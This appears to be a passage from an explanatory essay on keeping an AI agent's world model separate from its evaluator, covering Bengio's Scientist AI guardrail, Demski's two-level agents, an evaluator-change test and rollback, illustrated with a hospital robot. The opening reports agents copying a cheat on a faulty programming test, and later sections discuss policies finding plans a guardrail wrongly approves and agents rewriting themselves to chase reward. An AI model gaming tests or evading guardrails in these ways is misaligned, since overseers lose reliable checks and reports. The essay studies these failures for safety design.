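A warning from an honest teammate worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception to the pattern and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model in another team's study, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

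Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. He did not check whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record, instead of only labelling it, would stop the cheating from spreading.

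## Designs that let judgement inform prediction without corrupting it

A designer can protect a world model by keeping the evaluator's verdicts out of its training. Looser designs let the evaluator influence how much effort goes into a forecast, but only observations determine its content. These designs can produce a more useful model, but they leave more ways for errors to enter.

### Scientist AI

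Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose the strictest separation of judgement from prediction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their design, Scientist AI, has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. It has no goals and takes no actions beyond computing probabilities. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it.

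Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how they would train the central part, called the Predictor. For a statement y in a context x, it should learn to approximate

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is a prior and D_n is a fixed set of n observations. The correct answer depends on the prior and the evidence, whatever anyone would like it to be.

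Most of the evidence is text, which mixes facts with opinions, goals and lies. A processing step therefore rewrites almost all of it as records that a particular person claimed X. Only measurements, proofs, program outputs and the like count as facts. When the Predictor explains why someone claimed X, it must also estimate the probability that X is true. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio gave the example of people who say the Earth is flat. Given everything else in the data, the best explanation is that they share a false belief.

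The hospital robot could treat verdicts in the same way. Suppose it considers two possible incident rates for a corridor, 2% and 10%, and thinks 2% is nine times as likely, so its forecast is 2.8%. A nurse then calls the corridor dangerous, and nurses are twice as likely to say this about a corridor with the higher rate. The odds in favour of 2% fall from 9:1 to 9:2, and the forecast rises to 3.5%. The nurse's judgement changes the forecast only to the extent that nurses' complaints are evidence about incidents.

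The other main rule is that training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it must never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning from outcomes and choosing among saved versions by the accuracy of their forecasts after release. A version could score well on accuracy by making its own forecasts come true, like the exaggerated forecast that made a coin more predictable. Outcomes may still enter the dataset for a later training run as ordinary observations. This leaves the route through experience open, since warnings that kept a robot out of a corridor would also keep that corridor out of later datasets.

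LawZero intends the Predictor to serve first as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before a system acts, the guardrail compares the predicted log-odds of harm with and without the action, and blocks the action if the increase reaches a threshold, α. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of being startled if the robot enters the corridor and a 2% chance if it waits. The increase is

log(0.10/0.90) − log(0.02/0.98) ≈ 1.7,

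so a threshold of 1 would keep the robot out. The rule assumes that doing nothing is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues note that it needs separate analysis where inaction carries a risk of its own, as it would if the robot were carrying urgent medicine.

Their safety case sets an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount even behind the guardrail:

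chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, taken at the loss level where that share is largest. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

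The inequality is simple algebra once C and R are defined, so the argument depends on whether both are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training rewards such coordination. These are plausibility arguments, and it is harder to be confident about C. Training finds networks that predict well even though hardly any random network does, and the safety case requires that training not similarly favour dangerous networks among those that predict equally well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a goal-seeking process could still arise inside the network even if training doesn't reward it.

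The project is at an early stage. The 2026 paper specifies what the text-processing step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that early versions would probably not meet all the mathematical conditions, so trust in the first guardrails may have to come from testing.

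### Agents built on a predictor

A user could easily turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking how likely each plan is to achieve a goal and then carrying out the most promising one. The hospital robot already works this way. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* raises a related objection, that a system asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an agent to do it.

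Bengio accepts that people want agents, and he plans to build one from the Predictor. He told 80,000 Hours that the main danger is training a policy separately from its guardrail, because a clever policy could learn to find plans that the guardrail wrongly approves. Even a policy that only searched widely would have this problem. Suppose 100 dangerous shortcuts all score higher than any safe route, and the guardrail has a 2% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one shortcut gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the policy will then choose a dangerous shortcut.

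His remedy is to use the same network for both jobs and to train the policy not to exploit situations where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. The system would also refuse questions when its confidence in its own answer was low. He believes the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for this agent, but LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the published safety case does not cover agents built on top of the Predictor, deliberate misuse, or isolated honest mistakes.

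The amount of extra computing needed depends on the use. Bengio agreed in the interview that a monitor as capable as the system it checks would roughly double the computing needed, though a guardrail specialised in predicting harm might need less. An agentic version would need about as much computing as the leading models, which he said was beyond LawZero's means at the time.

Despite this objection, separating prediction from evaluation is still useful, although it does not prevent every failure. A robot that plans with an undistorted forecast of a 10% chance of an incident can still have a bad evaluator or receive a harmful task. But its forecast will not fall to 1.5% just because the evaluator penalizes incidents, so engineers have one fewer possible cause to check when something goes wrong.

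### Demski's two levels

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, describes a less complete separation in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. Credit assignment means using feedback about a whole system to decide which of its parts to change. Demski argues that this is easier for predictions than for actions. After a trip through the corridor, the robot knows whether someone stepped out, so it knows which way to move its forecast. If the trip scored badly, though, the robot needs a model to estimate what the slow route would have scored before it can tell whether it chose badly.

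This leads to an agent with two levels. The epistemic level learns to predict from observations and receives no reward. The instrumental level learns to act, using the epistemic level's predictions to work out which actions deserve credit. In the robot, the world model would belong to the epistemic level and the choice of route to the instrumental level.

Demski illustrates the danger of mixing judgement with prediction using the classifier systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. In these systems, many small procedures earned credit for good outputs and passed some of it back to whichever procedures had activated them. Parasitic procedures then appeared, which accumulated credit by activating useful procedures without contributing anything. A belief that earned credit whenever a trip went well could likewise survive without being true.

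But Demski is not satisfied with the separation. An agent has to concentrate on predicting important things and limit how much computation it uses, and both require practical judgement. Strict separation keeps that judgement from reaching the epistemic level, but practical concerns may corrupt that level if they do reach it.

Demski also doubts that an agent with two levels would "tile", meaning that it would choose the same design for its successors or later versions of itself. An agent that pursues reward has no obvious reason to keep a component that pursues accuracy. If it could rewrite itself, it might make every part pursue reward, and so destroy the accurate beliefs that made it effective. Demski presents this part of the essay as conjecture.

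In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes argues that an agent can endorse having parts with different training signals. He would be happy to own a copy of AlphaZero, although it is trained to win at chess and he cares about other things. If he could rewrite his own brain, he would not train his vision to maximise reward, because he wants to see what is there. A songbird needs separate signals because the part of its brain that controls the song should receive more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that decides whether to practise should find practice more rewarding when the song sounds worse.

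The robot's own scores partly support Byrnes. Suppose the robot considers a modification that would train its forecast towards pleasant outcomes and lower it from 10% to 1.5%. Using its present forecast, it predicts that the modified robot will take the corridor, worth 0.5, instead of the slow route, worth 0.6, so it should reject the change. If it used the forecast it would have afterwards, the corridor would appear to be worth 0.93, and the change would look like an improvement of 0.33. The agent therefore has to assess any change to its beliefs using the beliefs it has now.

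Even then, the robot has a reason to protect only the accuracy that affects its scores. It would agree to stop tracking open doors to save computation, because it would see no loss in doing so. The ethics committee would discover the change only when it introduced a rule about doors. A robot that was certain of a wrong forecast would also defend the error, as in the earlier case where a correction from 5% to 10% looked like a loss.

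Byrnes notes that AlphaZero is a safe companion because it does not pursue goals outside the game, but he cautions that more capable parts of an agent might try to trick one another. He worries most about a stage of training when the planner can undermine the other parts but does not yet understand and endorse the design. He suggests shortening that stage by making the protected parts harder to corrupt and by giving the planner good motivations early.

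### Weighting errors without steering beliefs

Partial coupling offers a way around Demski's dilemma. The evaluator decides which questions deserve more accuracy, network capacity and data, and observations alone decide which way each answer moves. Let w be the weight that the evaluator gives to the question of whether someone will step out. If the true chance is 10%, the robot's average loss on that question is

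w × [0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²],

and its slope is 2w(p − 0.1). The slope is zero at p = 10% whether w is 1 or 10. At a forecast of 5%, a tenfold weight makes the push upwards ten times stronger, but it does not move the point at which the pushing stops.

This works only if the weight applies to the question before anyone knows the answer. Suppose that the designer instead gives ten times the weight to trips on which someone did step out. The forecast then settles at

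(10 × 0.1) / (10 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 53%.

The designer may have described both rules as "weighting hazard errors tenfold", so the difference is easy to miss. The second rule has the same fault as replaying incidents more often than clear trips.

A higher weight can also make a correct forecast noisier. If a tenfold weight makes the robot move its forecast 10% of the way towards each new outcome instead of 1%, the forecast's standard deviation rises from about two percentage points to about seven, and the forecast will often fall below the 8% threshold by chance. The designer can prevent this by reducing the learning rate as the weight increases or by averaging the forecast over many updates.

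The guarantee also requires a model that can represent the true frequencies. Suppose that people step out on 10% of trips in the first corridor and 5% in the second, the robot has recorded equal numbers of trips in each, and its model has room for only one forecast to cover both. With equal weights, that forecast is 7.5%. If the evaluator gives the first corridor ten times the weight because it is more dangerous, the forecast becomes

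(10 × 10% + 1 × 5%) / 11 = 9.5%.

| Model | Forecast, first corridor | Forecast, second corridor | Loss per trip from wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, equal weights | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.10 in the first |
| One forecast, first corridor weighted tenfold | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0.15 in the second |
| Two forecasts, any positive weights | 10% | 5% | none |

The weighted model keeps the robot out of the dangerous corridor but also out of the safe one, which is worth 0.75. No score rewarded a false belief, but the evaluator's weights determined which corridor the simple model gets wrong, and changing its priorities would move the error. It would be better to use the evaluator to give the model enough capacity for a second forecast. Large neural networks have far more capacity than this model, but they also have far more to predict, so some version of the trade-off remains.

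Scientist AI itself uses partial coupling. Bengio and colleagues require at least a set share of the training weight to go to questions about the harm the guardrail is meant to prevent. Someone has to decide what counts as harm, so a judgement affects what the Predictor learns best, but the correct answer to each question is still the probability that the evidence supports. They also require the weights not to favour one possible future over another when the prior treats the two alike. This rules out much the same mistake as putting extra weight on incidents alone.

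A designer could also set a minimum weight for questions that seem unimportant. This would guard against the robot's blind spot for open doors, but it would use some capacity every day on information that might never matter. The evidence for this compromise is indirect and mixed. An added observation loss slightly helped MuZero in two board games but made value-guided planners less successful.

### The evaluator-change test

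If observations alone set the direction of learning, changing the scores should not change the forecasts. Engineers can test this by training two copies of the world model from the same starting point, on the same recorded trips in the same order. One copy uses the normal scores of +1 for a clear corridor and −4 for an incident, and the other swaps them. The engineers then compare the copies' forecasts of how likely someone is to step out if the robot takes the corridor.

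| How the world model learns | Forecast with normal scores | Forecast with swapped scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss alone | 10% | 10% |
| Prediction loss, with the question about people weighted tenfold | 10% | 10% |
| The worse outcome replayed four times as often | 31% | 2.7% |
| Beliefs also rewarded for high scores (λ = 2.5) | 1.5% | 45% |

The same faults can be harder to see when the change in scores is small. Moving an incident from −4 to −6 would shift the last robot's forecast only from 1.5% to 0.7%, and ordinary variation between training runs could hide that shift. Engineers should therefore first train several copies with identical scores and measure how much their forecasts differ.

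The question must also specify the action, because the scores affect which routes the robot chooses. Changing the scores should therefore change a forecast of next month's incidents, but not the predicted chance of an incident on a given trip down the corridor. For a language-model agent, engineers could keep the log of events fixed, change the verdicts attached to it, and ask the same factual questions. They should also check the agent's actions, which may imply different probabilities from those in its answers.

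Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance in a mathematically similar way. They consider ways of rearranging possible futures that leave the past and the prior unchanged, and require the Predictor's answers to stay the same when the question is rearranged to match. In one example, a number moves up or down a line at random, and the published forecast influences the direction. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. A Predictor that nudged the number towards +5 would fail, because after the swap it would be steering towards −5, while one that steered towards 0 would pass, because the swap leaves 0 in place.

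The evaluator-change test has similar gaps. If both sets of scores reward the same thing, such as a cheerful report, the test will not detect that reward's influence. Two copies that always forecast 50% would pass, so engineers also need to compare the forecasts with what happens. Two copies could also make identical forecasts but store them in different codes, one of which the evaluator decodes incorrectly.

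The test's largest gap comes from holding the evidence fixed, which removes the evaluator's influence on experience. A robot that avoids a corridor after early bad luck would pass, because both copies would learn from the same few trips. To detect that problem, engineers would have to let robots with different scores gather their own data, then compare the robots' forecasts with a camera's count. This is slower and exposes people to whatever the robots try.

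Bengio and colleagues write that their requirement is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour, and they hope to satisfy it by construction. One method they suggest splits the training loss in two. The first part learns explanations from past data. The second learns to forecast future consequences from those explanations, and a barrier stops its gradients from altering them. They have not yet shown that this is enough to meet the formal definition.

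### Managing updates

A design that keeps judgement and prediction separate at release can still lose that separation through later training. Hospital staff need to know which evaluator was in force when the robot learned something. If the robot's memory records only an average score of 0.5 over 100 corridor trips, that figure becomes outdated when the hospital changes the score for an incident from −4 to −6. If the memory records 90 clear trips, ten incidents and the evaluator's version, the robot can recalculate the average as 0.3 without changing its forecast. Versioning requires storage and someone to approve each version. The case for it is mostly practical. Forage, the data-collection system described earlier, keeps old versions of its lessons, but its better coverage is evidence for inherited lessons, not for versioning.

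The evaluator needs checking after every model update, even if nobody has changed it. Engineers can keep a set of recorded scenes with agreed scores, run them through the new model, and see whether the evaluator still gives those scores. The reversed code that sent the robot into the corridor during visiting hours would fail this test at once. If a subtler fault affects 5% of scenes, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected scene. If the fault affects 1% of scenes, the same chance requires about 300. The scenes have to come from the places where the robot works, and people have to score them, which is the main burden.

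Evidence for this kind of check is fairly strong, since fine-tuning damaged many of the frozen probes in Duan's experiments. Engineers should compare the scores as well as their order, because a uniform shift in scores leaves their order unchanged.

When a check fails, engineers may want to restore an earlier version of the agent. Restoring only the part they can read may not undo the change, because the agent's memory may preserve it, as Tallam's first pilot suggested. Retraining may not undo it either, since extra safety training did little for one of Shao and colleagues' self-trained models. A full rollback restores the weights, memory, instructions and evaluator from the same date. Mixing dates could pair an old evaluator with a code it wasn't designed to read.

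The agent's average reward is a poor trigger for rollback. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which an agent periodically compares its recent average reward with its lifetime average and undoes its latest changes if the recent average is lower. Demski compares this to a person who responds to a rough period by getting amnesia. If rewards fall steadily for reasons outside the agent's control, the agent can never learn anything.

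Suppose the robot has averaged 0.6 a trip on the slow route, and building work then lowers that route's value to 0.4. A new version learns to use the corridor, which is worth 0.5. That is below the lifetime average, so Schmidhuber's rule restores the old version, which now gets only 0.4 a trip. The rule would also keep a version whose score for an incident had drifted from −4 to −2, because that version would rate its corridor trips at 0.7. A fairer comparison would run both versions under present conditions and score them with the same approved evaluator.

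Rollback always discards some useful learning. The hospital can limit the loss by keeping the raw log of trips outside the part it restores, so the old version can relearn from the log without inheriting the faulty lessons. But rollback cannot undo changes outside the system. Patients the robot startled may still avoid the corridor, and the restored forecast will not include that change.

All these procedures need some outside check to show when the agent is wrong. To check forecasts, the hospital can use a camera's count, but it would need about 900 recorded trips to estimate a 10% incident rate to within two percentage points, the precision needed to distinguish it from the robot's 8% threshold. To check scores, the hospital has to ask people, who may disagree or reward what pleases them, as the satisfied users of the misleading shopping assistant did. Reviewers should therefore judge a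 recorded outcome before they see the robot's forecast or its explanation.

The earlier experiments with separate evaluators in agent loops are good evidence that outside checks help when they can observe the outcome. The checks' independence also matters, because if the camera and the robot used the same vision model, a person the robot failed to see could also be missing from the count. *AI Safety* (2026), which places Scientist AI within a wider safety architecture, recommends supplementing the Predictor with varied and partly independent controls.
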